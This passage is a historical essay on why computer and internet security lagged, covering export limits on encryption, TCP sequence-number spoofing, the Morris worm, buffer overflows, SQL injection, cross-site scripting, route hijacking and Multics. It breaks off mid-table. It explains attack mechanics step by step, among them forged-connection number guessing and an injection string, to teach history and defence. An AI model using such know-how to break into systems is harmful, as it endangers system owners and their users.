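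In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. A grand jury investigated whether its spread abroad made him an illegal arms exporter, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. From 1992, companies could easily get an export licence for some products with 40-bit keys, meaning keys made of 40 binary digits. There are 2^40 such keys, about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tests a million a second can try them all in less than 13 days. The same machine would need about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the American government's 1977 standard. Developers therefore had to produce a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans, or leave encryption out. Rosenthal notes that many smaller companies left it out, and that a single strong version did not become practical until about 2000.

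"It wasn't that people didn't care about security," he wrote, "it was because they cared about staying out of jail." That is a good explanation for the lack of encryption while the public was coming online, but it doesn't explain the guessable passwords and anonymous telephone lines that Metcalfe described, because fixing those didn't require an export licence.

### Outsiders who were already inside

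Clark gives a simpler explanation for the rest. He told Timberg that the designers knew some people could not be trusted, but "thought we could exclude them." Other veterans support this. Denning remembered the ARPANET as open to only a small number of institutions. David Walden, who helped build the IMPs at BBN, told Xconomy that if someone at one of the sites had misbehaved, "somebody would have been fired."

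A threat model that relies on employers to discipline users can work while every user has an employer. But two schoolboys had obtained a master password in 1973, and anybody with the right telephone number could connect without giving a name. At least the readers of Metcalfe's memo therefore knew, about nine years before the ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, that outsiders would not stay out. The advertisement that a DEC salesman sent to hundreds of users in 1978 showed that insiders could be a nuisance too. The official in charge of the network called it "A FLAGRANT VIOLATION" and promised action to prevent another. Rosenthal thinks the reprimand largely stopped such advertisements for 16 years.

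Clark has since described a deeper mistake. The designers assumed that people who trusted each other would communicate and that people who didn't would not. If that were true, encryption between the two ends would solve most of the problem. They didn't foresee that most people would communicate with strangers, opening email and visiting websites without knowing whether they were safe. Someone who fears that a letter contains anthrax would rather have a trained inspector open it first, but encryption keeps the letter sealed until it arrives.

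This is the best evidence in the internet's history for the view that security must wait. The designers would have secured private messages between colleagues, which would have done little about malicious attachments or spam. Early protection would have been incomplete but still useful, because it would have stopped eavesdroppers.

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, recorded what the designers had wanted instead. He listed seven goals in order of importance:

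1. Communication must continue when networks or the machines between them fail.
2. The internet must support several types of service.
3. It must accommodate a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations must be able to manage their own parts.
5. It must be cost effective.
6. Attaching a computer must take little effort.
7. It must be possible to account for the resources people use.

Security is missing from the paper's list of goals. The first goal could have covered attacks, but Clark discussed it without hinting that anyone might cause a failure deliberately. When he annotated the paper in 2013, he found the omission "somewhat odd" and could not reconstruct what he had been thinking. He had put security first in a new list of goals around 2008.

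Cerf, Kent and Clark all say that they had thought about security. Clark wrote in an undated draft, *A social embedding of network security*, that the designers had known for at least 20 years that the internet had security problems. His 1988 list is therefore better evidence of the designers' priorities than of what they knew. He warned in 1988 that a different order of priorities would have produced an entirely different network, and that designers of a commercial network would have put accounting near the top.

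The historian Janet Abbate defends the founders. She told Timberg that there was little on the ARPANET worth stealing: "They thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank." She also thinks the designers valued openness partly in reaction to AT&T's closed telephone network. Fidler doesn't dispute that the early network was a trusting community, but he considers that story incomplete because the military was building an encrypted network at the same time. DuPont and Fidler's work suggests that the civilian rules never acquired encryption partly because the people who most needed it could already add it at the edge of the network.

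These explanations are more compatible than the people who offer them sometimes admit. The civilians had little to protect, the military had its own equipment, and the law discouraged sharing it with the public. These could all be true even if the designers knew about eavesdropping. The designers did not foresee who would use the network, and on this point Abbate's defence is persuasive. David Crocker, who helped develop email, went further and told Timberg that it was "silly" to think anyone could have solved these problems decades ago when nobody can solve them now. His argument works for spam, but some of the early flaws were much easier to fix.

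### How to forge a sender

One such flaw let an intruder pose as another computer. Berkeley Unix, an operating system common at universities in the 1980s, let administrators list other computers as trusted. People could log in from those computers without a password, and the system recognised a trusted computer by the address on its packets.

A forger can write any address on a packet, but the reply goes to the computer that really has that address. This gave TCP some accidental protection, because opening a connection takes three steps:

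1. The caller asks for a connection and supplies a starting number for its packets.
2. The receiver replies with a starting number of its own.
3. The caller acknowledges this by sending back the receiver's number plus one.

A forger never sees the reply in the second step and so must guess the number in it. That number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a blind guess will almost certainly fail.

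The designers of TCP intended the starting sequence number to prevent a computer from mistaking a stray packet from an old connection for part of a new one, not to keep anybody out. The 1981 standard therefore specified that the number be taken from a clock that advanced every four microseconds. The programmers of Berkeley Unix used a simpler method, raising the number by a fixed amount every second and again with every connection.

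In February 1985 Robert T. Morris, then a student working at Bell Labs, explained in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* how to exploit predictable starting numbers. Suppose a target computer raises its starting number by 128,000 with each connection. The forger first connects from their own address and receives the starting number 2,021,952,000. The forger then requests a second connection, using the address of a computer the target trusts. The target sends its reply to the trusted computer, so the forger can't see it, but can work out that it contains 2,022,080,000 and sends back 2,022,080,001. The target then accepts the forger's commands as if they came from the trusted computer.

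The real trusted computer will receive a reply to a request it never sent, and will signal the target to cancel the connection. To prevent this, the forger can first flood the trusted computer with so many requests that it can't respond. The forger never sees the results of any command, but a single command is enough if it makes the target trust every computer in the world.

Steven Bellovin, also at Bell Labs, described the attack again in April 1989, in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*. He criticised trusting addresses at all, and suggested that computers generate their starting numbers by encrypting a counter, so that nobody could predict the next one. On Christmas Day 1994, an intruder used the technique to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher in San Diego. Shimomura published a record of the packets, in which the starting numbers rose by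 128,000 with each new connection.

The internet's engineers published Bellovin's recommended repair as RFC 1948 in May 1996. It sets

starting number = *M* + *F*(the two computers' addresses and port numbers, a secret)

where *M* is the old clock and *F* is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that an outsider can't calculate the result. (A port number identifies which program on a computer a connection is for.) Every pair of computers now gets a different offset from the clock. A forger who connects honestly learns the offset for the forger's own address, which is no help in guessing the one for the trusted computer. The clock still advances, so the original defence against stray packets survives.

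More than eleven years passed between Morris's paper and RFC 1948, and none of the founders' excuses explains the delay. The flaw did not depend on who would use the internet or what they would use it for. The repair added no noticeable burden and concealed no messages. A manufacturer could also change its own starting numbers without anyone else's consent and still communicate with every other computer. A manufacturer who read Bellovin in 1989 would have found the flaw among many others, with no known victim, and might reasonably have worked on something else first, but the repair was so easy that this excuses little of the delay. In 2001 the researcher Michal Zalewski tested a range of operating systems and found that several still produced numbers an attacker could predict. Expert knowledge was plainly not enough. The most likely reason is the incentives that Ross Anderson described, since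 customers could not see the flaw and had not yet suffered from it.

### The worm of November 1988

Morris is better known for the worm he released on 2 November 1988, which did not need forged starting numbers. It guessed passwords and exploited the trust between Berkeley Unix machines. It also exploited programming errors, including a kind of memory overflow that Timberg says researchers had identified in the 1960s.

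Morris does not seem to have meant to cause damage. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake the answer, so he made it install itself anyway about one time in seven. This was so often that machines ran more and more copies until they could do nothing else, and thousands crashed.

Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news arrived. According to Timberg, an engineer from a leading computer company admitted responsibility for the flaw. "Damn," the engineer said. "I thought I had fixed that bug." So the manufacturer had known about the flaw and tried to repair it. The attack angered people who had thought of the network as a community, because one of its members had carried it out. It also put the internet on national television.

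The worm did change how people organised their defences. Within weeks DARPA set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where administrators could report attacks and get warnings. The internet's standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later created an area for security work. Steve Crocker, David's brother and another early network engineer, volunteered to run it. In a May 2026 message to the Internet-history mailing list, Crocker recalled suggesting that every standard be required to include a "Security Considerations" section. He meant security in general, not only encryption. Brian Carpenter looked up when Crocker took the post and found it was about October 1989, which Crocker confirmed. The date of the rule itself depends on Crocker's memory, though Carpenter independently thought such sections had become normal around 1989.

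Authors could obey the rule without doing any work. Carpenter recalled in his message to the list that most of the sections were very weak for many years, and that many consisted of the stock sentence that security issues were not discussed. Authors who wanted to write a useful section had little guidance until 2003, when Rescorla and Korver published their advice on threat models. They too described the earlier sections as relatively weak. For about fourteen years, the internet's engineers officially agreed that every standard should address security, but they often gave it only one sentence. Public alarm had produced the requirement, but authors who ignored it still suffered none of the resulting harm.

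### Two retrofits

People who built the early internet disagree about whether it can still be made secure. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who has catalogued security failures since 1985, told Timberg that "you can't add it on later." Cerf told the South China Morning Post that security "is retrofittable into the internet". The web largely supports Cerf's view, but the system that routes traffic across the internet lends more support to Neumann's.

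Web encryption began quickly. Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, appeared in January 1993. By the middle of 1994, the browser company Netscape had designed a first version of SSL, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Rosenthal takes this as evidence that the internet's designers were right to leave security to the programs at its edges, because Netscape could add encryption without changing the network. Netscape found serious faults in the first version and did not release it. A third version, in November 1996, became the basis of the encryption browsers use now.

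Most websites then did without encryption for two decades. Export rules were one obstacle. Another was that a site needed a certificate, a signed statement of which key belongs to it, and certificates cost money and took effort to install. In 2013, disclosures about NSA surveillance gave many companies a reason to adopt encryption. From late 2015 a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, issued certificates free and automatically, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted site "Not secure". Google reported in October 2025 that the encrypted share of pages loaded in Chrome had risen from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent by about 2020, and had stayed near that level. It planned that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site.

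Internet routing lacks two advantages that let the web adopt encryption gradually. Each site that adopted it protected its own visitors immediately, whatever other sites did, and a few browser makers could put pressure on everyone else.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. Originally nothing stopped a network from announcing addresses that belonged to somebody else. In RFC 827, published in 1982, Eric Rosen of BBN warned that traffic might never arrive if a machine falsely claimed to be a good route, and advised programmers to bear this in mind. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company, which had orders to block YouTube within the country, mistakenly announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world. Much of the world's YouTube traffic went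 to Pakistan, and the site was unreachable for about two hours.

Engineers knew early on that networks could sign their announcements, but someone has to vouch that a signature belongs to the rightful owner of the addresses. Several countries, including Russia, refused to depend on a single authority with ties to the United States, because an authority that can confirm a network's claim can also withdraw the confirmation and cut the network off. Their fear had some basis, since Dutch police once ordered the registry that allocates Europe's addresses to revoke a network's allocation. The registry replied that it had no technical means of doing so, but a signing system would provide one.

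The five regional registries now let the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce them. Other networks can then reject an announcement that conflicts with the record. For the older and more widely used kind of internet address, the share of routes with such a record passed half in May 2024 and was still only a little over half in 2025. The record confirms only where a route ends, so an attacker can still announce a false path that finishes at the right network. A 2017 standard would verify every step of the path, but hardly anyone has adopted it.

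Signing its records protects a network only to the extent that other networks check them. Networks that check still accept routes without signed records, because rejecting every such route would cut them off from a large part of the internet. They can't tell whether an unsigned route comes from a lazy operator or a dishonest one.

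## Did remedies for software flaws have to wait for public failures?

Software flaws are a clearer test than internet routing of whether protection has to wait until people understand a danger, because a programmer can usually fix a program without anyone else's cooperation. If protection does have to wait, we would expect remedies to appear only after attackers have done serious damage.

Two classes of software flaw have caused much of the security trouble since the 1980s. In a memory overflow, a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it. In an injection, a program runs a stranger's text as a command. For each class, four dates help answer the question: when somebody first described the danger, when a workable remedy existed, when the flaw first did large public harm, and when the remedy came into wide use.

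### Writing past the end of a buffer

A program reserves a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for data it expects to receive. In C and some other languages, nothing automatically stops the program from writing past the end of the buffer and overwriting whatever comes next.

Suppose a login program reserves eight characters for the password a user types, and keeps a scrambled copy of the correct password in the next eight. It scrambles whatever the user types and lets the user in if the result matches the copy. An attacker who knows that "openopen" scrambles to "k3v9tz1b" can type one straight after the other:

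```
                 Typed password    Scrambled copy
Before typing    (empty)           q7Xm2LpA
After typing     openopen          k3v9tz1b
```

The first eight characters fill the buffer and the other eight replace the copy. The program scrambles "openopen", finds a match, and lets the attacker in. Some overflows are worse, because memory also holds the address of the instruction the computer will go to when it finishes its current task. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the computer run the attacker's own instructions.

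A newsletter from October 1978 describes a real precedent for the login trick. It is quoted in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)* (2026), a discussion among veterans of the Unix operating system. Some users had copied the system's source code when an administrator accidentally left it readable for about half an hour. They found that the login program did not check the length of a password properly, so they could log in by typing a password of a certain length followed by its scrambled form.

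An older Unix program had a similar fault. In 2025 the only known copy of the fourth edition of Unix, from 1973, turned up on a magnetic tape. sigma star's *Fixing a Buffer Overflow in UNIX v4 Like It's 1973* (2025) examines its "su" program, which gives full control of the machine to anyone who types the right password. The program reserves 100 characters for the password but keeps reading until the user presses Enter, and a long line crashed it. The article describes a repair, made using only the editor and compiler on the tape, that counts the characters and stops at the limit. It lengthened the source file from 741 bytes to 811, so a programmer in 1973 could have made it in a few minutes.

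### Why nobody minded the crashes

Doug McIlroy worked at Bell Labs with the people who wrote Unix. In *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (2014), he recalled that even there, the idea that an attacker could turn an ordinary bug into a security hole was "not a commonplace back then". Programmers made their buffers bigger than they thought anyone would need, and tolerated a crash if somebody typed something outlandish. Dennis Ritchie, one of Unix's creators, once fed an enormous line of input to almost every standard program. Many crashed, and none of his colleagues was surprised. In a 2026 message, McIlroy described their attitude to a crash as "so what?" and said it changed with the Morris worm of 1988.

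This attitude was reasonable for most programs. If a text editor runs with only its user's privileges, a user who overflows one of its buffers gains nothing new. But "su", the login program, and programs that answer network requests have privileges that the user lacks. The same mistake became more dangerous as computers ran more of these programs for strangers, which somewhat supports the view that people learn what to protect through use.

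Some specialists, however, had understood the danger much earlier. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described an operating system that copied data to an address it had not properly checked. A user could overwrite part of the system with instructions and seize control of the machine. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes this passage as evidence that people understood overflows by 1972. The fault was an unchecked address rather than an overlong line, so the match isn't exact. But Anderson also warned that a program able to write beyond its own area could escape the limits of its programming language, and he wanted computers to check that incoming data did not overflow its array, the numbered list reserved for it.

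sigma star therefore goes too far in concluding that this knowledge "had not yet come of age" in 1973. Anderson's panel had it, but the authors of Unix apparently did not. Even specialists later forgot how old it was. In 2006 a contributor to a security mailing list inferred that overflows had not been well known inside the security community before 1988. Blue Boar (2006), in *18th anniversary of Internet worm a.k.a. Morris worm*, replied with a link to Anderson's study and the observation that "at least some communities" had known about them and exploited them by 1972.

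Another group, between those communities and the Unix authors, broke systems for fun. Natalie (2026), another veteran in the Unix discussion, remembered that finding ways to crash or compromise the system was a sport at Johns Hopkins University, where he spent much of his time on the student staff finding and fixing such faults.

### Hoare's customers

The general remedy, checking array bounds, is older than any of these stories. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980) describes a version of the programming language ALGOL that Hoare helped to build at Elliott Brothers, a British computer maker, which delivered it in mid-1963. Whenever a program used an item in an array, the computer checked that the item's number was within the array's range. A program that referred to item 101 in a list of 100 would stop with a comprehensible error message.

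Many years later, the company offered to let customers switch off the checks to make their programs run faster. The customers unanimously refused, because they knew how often such errors happened in everyday use and how disastrous an undetected one could be. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that in 1980 many language designers and users still had not learned this lesson. He thought that in any respectable branch of engineering, omitting such elementary precautions would have been illegal long ago.

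Hoare called the principle behind the checks "security", but he was worried about programmers' mistakes, not attackers. The same checks also stop spies, so people could add them without first imagining a spy or agreeing on what computers were for.

The story about the customers depends on Hoare's memory, and he may not always have told it the same way. According to notes on another of his talks, posted in the online discussion *Pascal and its Successors*, the customers did not know that they could trade safety for speed. Perhaps they did not know at first and the company asked them later. On either account, they used the checks for years without demanding their removal.

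The checks slowed programs down. The same notes say that Hoare's first machine took about 500 microseconds for each operation and needed two tests for each use of an array. If each test took one operation, the checks would add 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to a program that used arrays a million times. Hoare designed his ALGOL for a machine 60 times faster, which would cut the delay to about 17 seconds.

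Early Unix programmers had a similar excuse. One of them, scj (2014), said it was embarrassing to read later about hackers who exploited these bugs, but argued that checking every array was often impractical on small, slow machines where a program and its data had to fit into 64 kilobytes or less.

This is a fair defence of the 1973 code as a whole, but not of "su", where users would not have noticed one extra comparison for each character typed. It also doesn't explain why Hoare's customers accepted the overhead on machines that were also limited. They probably did so because they were running their own calculations and would have suffered from a wrong answer themselves. At Bell Labs an overflow usually meant a crash, and the user could try again.

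### From the worm to memory-safe languages

After the 1988 worm, many programmers became more careful, but they kept writing operating systems and network software in C. This suggests that they had not only been waiting for a public failure before changing their habits. In 1996 a hacker known as Aleph One published clear instructions for exploiting buffer overflows, and attacks spread. Cowan, Wagle and colleagues called buffer overflows the "vulnerability of the decade" in *Buffer Overflows*.

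By then specialists were discussing remedies openly. Fulton (1998), in *Bounds checking*, quotes a list of three remedies: using a language such as Java that does not let programmers handle buffers directly, using a compiler that adds bounds checks automatically, or writing programs that never overflow. The compilers for Ada, Modula and Pascal already added them. Speed was still an objection. Neuman (1996), in *at the risk of another flamefest*, quotes a message from a July 1996 argument about adding checks to C programs. Its writer granted that the result would be slower, but preferred slow programs to insecure ones.

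Shostack + Friends Blog credits Aleph One's openness for the defences later added to compilers and operating systems, and blames secrecy for the long delay before them. Secrecy may help explain the delay before 1988, but the delay continued after that year's worm made the danger public. Many of the later defences only made overflows harder to exploit and left the faulty code in place.

Web application programmers solved the problem more completely, partly by accident. In *Security Mindset*, elspood recalled that overflows disappeared from these applications once programmers could no longer use the functions that manage memory. Programmers who chose Java or a similar language for its convenience were protected even if they didn't know what an overflow was.

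Operating systems took longer, because their programmers need direct control of memory. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, offers similar control to C and C++ but by default prevents most memory errors, including overflows and the use of memory after the program has given it up. Google began to write parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. The memory-safety flaws it found in Android each year fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that in 2025 such flaws made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The usual share in the industry is about 70 percent.

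Google found about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of its C and C++ code. At that rate, Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust would contain about 5,000. Google's engineers found one, an overflow in a program for handling images, and fixed it before release. Android's memory manager would have prevented attackers from exploiting it anyway.

The comparison makes Rust look somewhat better than it is, because people have had longer to search the older C and C++ code. But even if they eventually find another 50 flaws in the Rust code, it will still have only about a hundredth as many per line as the C and C++ code. The fall in Android's total is also good evidence, because it doesn't depend on counting flaws per line.

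Google's programmers also spent about 25 percent less time reviewing changes written in Rust than changes written in C++, and they withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep called this speed the biggest surprise. Even so, new Rust code did not overtake new C++ code in Google's own work on Android until 2025, 37 years after the worm and 62 years after Elliott Brothers delivered its checks.

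Part of that delay reflects missing knowledge. People had known about the danger for decades, but they lacked a remedy that preserved the speed and control operating systems need, and finding one took research. A contributor to the 2026 Unix discussion who had not accepted the old argument for general bounds checks observed that Rust and another recent language, Go, now perform them automatically.

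### How a name becomes a command

Most large websites keep their information in a database and request it in a language called SQL. A site with a telephone directory might send the database this two-line query, placing whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks:

```
SELECT number FROM phonebook
WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

A visitor who types `Smith' OR 'a'='a` changes the second line to

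```
WHERE name = 'Smith' OR 'a'='a'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the next part as a command. Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every number in the directory. This attack is called SQL injection. With other commands, an attacker may be able to change or delete records.

A parameterised query prevents it by keeping the command and the name apart:

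```
SELECT number FROM phonebook
WHERE name = ?
```

The database works out what this command does before it handles the name. It then receives the visitor's text separately and uses it only as the value to look for. If the visitor tries the same trick, the database searches for a person literally named `Smith' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous characters or past attacks. (A language model has no such separate channel for data, which is one reason prompt injection is harder to stop.)

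The first public description of the attack appeared on Christmas Day 1998 in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), which explained how website visitors could add their own commands to queries for Microsoft's database software. rain.forest.puppy, whom eSecurity Planet identifies as Jeff Forristal, wrote that a colleague had reported this to Microsoft and that the company had replied it was not a problem.

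The article also gave remedies. A programmer could double each quotation mark, which tells the database to treat it as part of the text, and check that anything meant to be a number contains only digits. "Best of all", the programmer could store the commands on the database server and pass the visitor's text to them as parameters. Microsoft's software could already do this, so here too the remedy was available before anyone publicly described the attack.

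Forristal, writing as rain forest puppy (2000), described in *How I hacked PacketStorm* how he had gained an administrator's powers over a security website's discussion forum, along with access to about 800 scrambled passwords. In the trial version of the forum's software, one command contained 24 values from the user. The programmers had put quotation marks around 20 of them and made them safe, but they had left four numbers unprotected, and Forristal exploited one of these.

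This time he advised cleaning every value and did not mention parameters. Cleaning was a weak remedy because programmers had to remember to do it each time, and the forum's programmers had tried and missed four values. Parameters would not have covered everything either, because the forum also let visitors supply the name of a database table, and a parameter usually can't stand for a table's name.

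Forristal thought that many programmers who knew about other dangerous habits were unaware of this one. They also had less reason to care at first, because few websites in the late 1990s used full Microsoft SQL Server databases, as he later told eSecurity Planet. Large-scale harm came about ten years after his article. Tom Cross of IBM said in eWeek (2009) that criminals had learned to exploit the flaw broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. The Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for notable discoveries and failures, cited a report that automated attacks had compromised more than half a million websites in one year.

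Programmers adopted parameters gradually, often because newer tools made them convenient, so their wide use has no clear starting date. PHP, a very common language for websites, kept its oldest MySQL functions, which did not support parameters, until December 2015.

### Why the web page is harder to protect

Cross-site scripting is a similar attack on the visitor's browser. A web page mixes text with tags, instructions in angle brackets, some of which tell the browser to run a program called a script. Suppose a search site repeats each visitor's search term at the top of the results. An attacker can write a link whose search term is a script and persuade someone to click it. The site copies the script into the results page, and the victim's browser runs it as if the site had written it. The script can read what the site shows the victim and send it to the attacker.

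On 2 February 2000, CERT/CC, the emergency response centre that DARPA had set up after the Morris worm, and several US government bodies jointly published a warning titled *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*. CERT/CC had received no reports of malicious use. The warning explains that discussion sites had long removed tags that one user posted for others to read, but many other sites had overlooked text that went back only to the person who sent it, since nobody seemed to have a reason to attack themselves.

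The public did not immediately see the point. The next day Shockro (2000), in *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02*, asked a security mailing list whether there was anything "seriously harmful about this". A day later Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, corrected press reports, starting with the misconception that the problem was a single bug.

The basic remedy is to encode text before putting it on the page. The site replaces each "<" with the code `&lt;`, which tells the browser to display an angle bracket instead of starting a tag. But this is enough only in some parts of a page. CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, a guide issued with the warning, lists different dangerous characters for different places, including these:

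| Where the site puts the text | Characters that can change its meaning |
|---|---|
| In an ordinary paragraph | Angle brackets and "&" |
| Between quotation marks inside a tag | The matching quotation mark |
| Inside a tag, without quotation marks | Spaces and tabs |
| In a web address | Spaces, tabs, new lines, "&" and sometimes "%" |
| Inside a script | Semicolons, parentheses, curly braces and new lines |

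The table leaves out some dangers. A computer can represent the same character in more than one way, so a site that removes the usual form of "<" may miss another form that the browser recognises. CERT/CC therefore told sites to specify which character set each page used. *Cross Site Scripting Info*, from the makers of the popular Apache web server, describes another problem. If users can supply the address for a link, they can begin it with "javascript:", and many browsers will run whatever follows as a script, even if the site has encoded the address correctly.

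A parameterised query avoids such lists because the database receives the command and the data separately. A browser receives both in one page, so programmers have to encode each piece of text for the context in which it appears. To do that, they need to know all the contexts, including the odd ones that browsers create when they try to correct a page's mistakes.

The early advice reflects this difficulty. CERT/CC preferred encoding characters to removing them because encoding preserves what the user wrote, but it warned that encoding everything could take a lot of computing power. It advised sites that did filter text to allow only characters known to be safe, an approach called default-deny. Yet its sample programs in C++ and JavaScript removed only a list of bad characters. CERT/CC also recommended filtering text just before it goes onto the page, since text can enter a database without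 passing through the web server. Apache conceded that encoding inside tags and scripts was "less understood" and that no single set of steps guaranteed protection.

The first large public failure came in October 2005, when Samy Kamkar released a script on the social network MySpace. The script added him as a friend of anyone who viewed an infected profile and copied itself to the viewer's profile. It reached more than a million profiles in less than a day. MySpace had been removing the word "javascript" from what users wrote, but Kamkar split the word across two lines, and some browsers put it back together.

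### Comparing the dates

Some of these dates are approximate, especially in the last column, because programmers adopted the remedies gradually.

| Flaw | First description | First known remedy | First large public harm | Wide use of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory overflow | 1972, in Anderson's study | 1963, in Elliott's ALGOL | 1988, the Morris worm | From the late 1990s in web and business software; the 2020s in Android |
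| SQL injection | December 1998 | By December 1998 | About 2008 | Gradually, into the 2010s |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | February 2000, but incomplete | October 2005 | From about 2010 |

A remedy for overflows existed 25 years before they first caused large harm. The lead was about ten years for SQL injection and more than five for cross-site scripting. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can devise protection until the public has suffered. Engineers had built the remedies for overflows and SQL injection before anyone described the attacks, because those remedies had other uses.

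The last two columns seem to give more support to the view that security has to wait, since most programmers adopted the remedies during or after the years of large attacks. But this could partly reflect which flaws people remember. If programmers had adopted bounds checks everywhere in the 1960s, there would have been no famous overflow attacks, and nobody would now choose overflows as an example. Hoare's customers avoided the problem this way, so most histories of computer security have no incidents to describe in their case.

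The attacks also probably didn't teach most programmers what to do. Remedies often came into wide use when toolmakers built them into programming tools. In 2010, for example, the web framework Ruby on Rails began to encode text by default, which protected sites whose programmers had never heard of Kamkar. Only a few toolmakers had to understand the problem, as long as other programmers were willing to use the tool. But elspood, who spent years looking for ways to make it impossible for programmers to introduce whole classes of flaw, found practical ones for only about 80 percent of the vulnerabilities in web applications.

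### The argument under elspood's post

elspood had tested one organisation's website every year and reported the same cross-site scripting flaw each time. The organisation kept adding filters to block the particular attack in the latest report, and the next year elspood would use a different one. The remedy it needed was to encode its output for the right context. elspood compared these filters to airport security, which makes travellers remove their shoes because of an attack that somebody has already tried.

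Even so, elspood thought failed fixes were useful because the industry had needed many of them before it understood the right one, and because one more attack might finally make someone switch from filtering input to encoding output.

A commenter replied that this was true of the average software developer, but that a few people had known the correct fix from the beginning. elspood agreed that some had worked it out faster than others, but said that knowledge had spread slowly even within the small field of information security. elspood added that the people who understood encoding early still needed time to define a "context" precisely enough to be confident they had covered every unusual case.

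The commenter is right about SQL injection, where the best remedy appeared in the first public article. The commenter is also largely right about cross-site scripting, since CERT/CC recommended encoding in its original guide, before it knew of any malicious attack. But Apache admitted that encoding inside tags and scripts was poorly understood, so even the experts had only part of the fix in 2000. This supports elspood's point about definitions.

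elspood is also right that the knowledge spread slowly. A guide to secure programming, in a chapter called *Prevent Cross-Site (XSS) Malicious Content*, presents filtering and encoding as alternatives. The programmer Simon Willison was still answering basic questions about the subject more than a decade after the CERT/CC guide. In 2012 Willison called input validation "a red herring" as a defence against injection, and a year later he told someone who wanted to clean input, "Don't cleanse. Escape instead." ("Escaping" is another word for encoding.)

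The dates give less support to elspood's suggestion that many fixes had to fail first. Apache's engineers recognised the "javascript:" problem by thinking about how browsers behave, not by studying a disaster. More examples probably helped people complete the list of contexts, but nobody had to be harmed to produce them. elspood's own examples came from yearly tests that the organisation had paid for, and the organisation still chose to block them one at a time.

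## What happened when security was designed in first

Bounds checks and parameterised queries each stop one kind of attack. Some designers tried to secure a whole system before the public had it. If security has to wait until people understand a technology, we would expect these designers to have guarded against the wrong things. Five such attempts between 1965 and 2008 had mixed results, and most of the failures had other causes.

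### Multics

In 1965 MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs planned Multics as a "computer utility", one large machine serving many customers. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) explain that its designers made security a primary goal because customers might have conflicting interests. MIT had already run a smaller shared computer, so the designers had some idea of how people would use Multics.

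Multics sorted programs into numbered **rings**. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and users' programs ran in rings with higher numbers. A program could not access anything reserved for a lower-numbered ring. To open a file, a user's program had to call ring 0 through a fixed entry point, or gate, where the system checked the request. This protected the operating system from mistakes in users' programs, but a mistake in ring 0 could still expose everything.

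The designers also avoided most buffer overflows. They wrote Multics mainly in PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a maximum length, and the compiled program cut off anything longer. The hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. If an overflow still happened, it usually overwrote unused memory instead of the address the computer would go to next. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems.

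Karger and Schell had both worked on Multics at MIT before they evaluated it as Air Force officers. The Pentagon wanted people with Secret clearance to share a machine with people using Top Secret data. The Air Force proposed improving Multics for this, but Honeywell, which by then sold the system, replied that it was already secure enough. The two officers set out to prove otherwise, and in 1974 they reported that they had broken in without using privileged accounts on the machines they attacked.

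They also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon, which showed that the attack through software updates that James Anderson had feared in 1972 would work. The trap door was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. The 1974 report hinted that it existed, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message.

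They still rated Multics well above its competitors and thought it could serve users who all had clearances. Before it served anyone without one, they wanted Honeywell to rebuild it around a security kernel, a working version of Anderson's reference monitor. Work on the kernel began, but the Air Force ordered it to stop in August 1976. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

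In a 2002 paper, Karger and Schell argued that the systems then on sale were less secure than Multics had been in the early 1970s. Ring 0, the most privileged part of Multics, occupied about 628 kilobytes in 1973, while one security module for Linux, with its sample policy, took up about 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself. They admitted that these figures were inexact. Multics also had almost no buffer overflows, which is better evidence, although attackers had far fewer Multics machines to practise on. Schell had a financial interest in the argument, because his company sold a security kernel of the kind the paper recommended.

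Fewer than a hundred sites ran Multics. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, notes that IBM and DEC sold cheaper and more popular machines, and that people found Unix easier to use. Karger and Schell add that the developers of small computers wrongly concluded that a machine with one user needed less protection. The internet later connected those machines to others.

### The Orange Book

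The US Defense Department next tried to create a market for secure systems. In 1983 it published criteria for rating commercial products, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, and in 1985 it made them an official department standard. The lowest rating, D, was for products that failed to meet the requirements for any higher rating.

| Class | Main requirement added at this level |
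|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can limit who uses their files |
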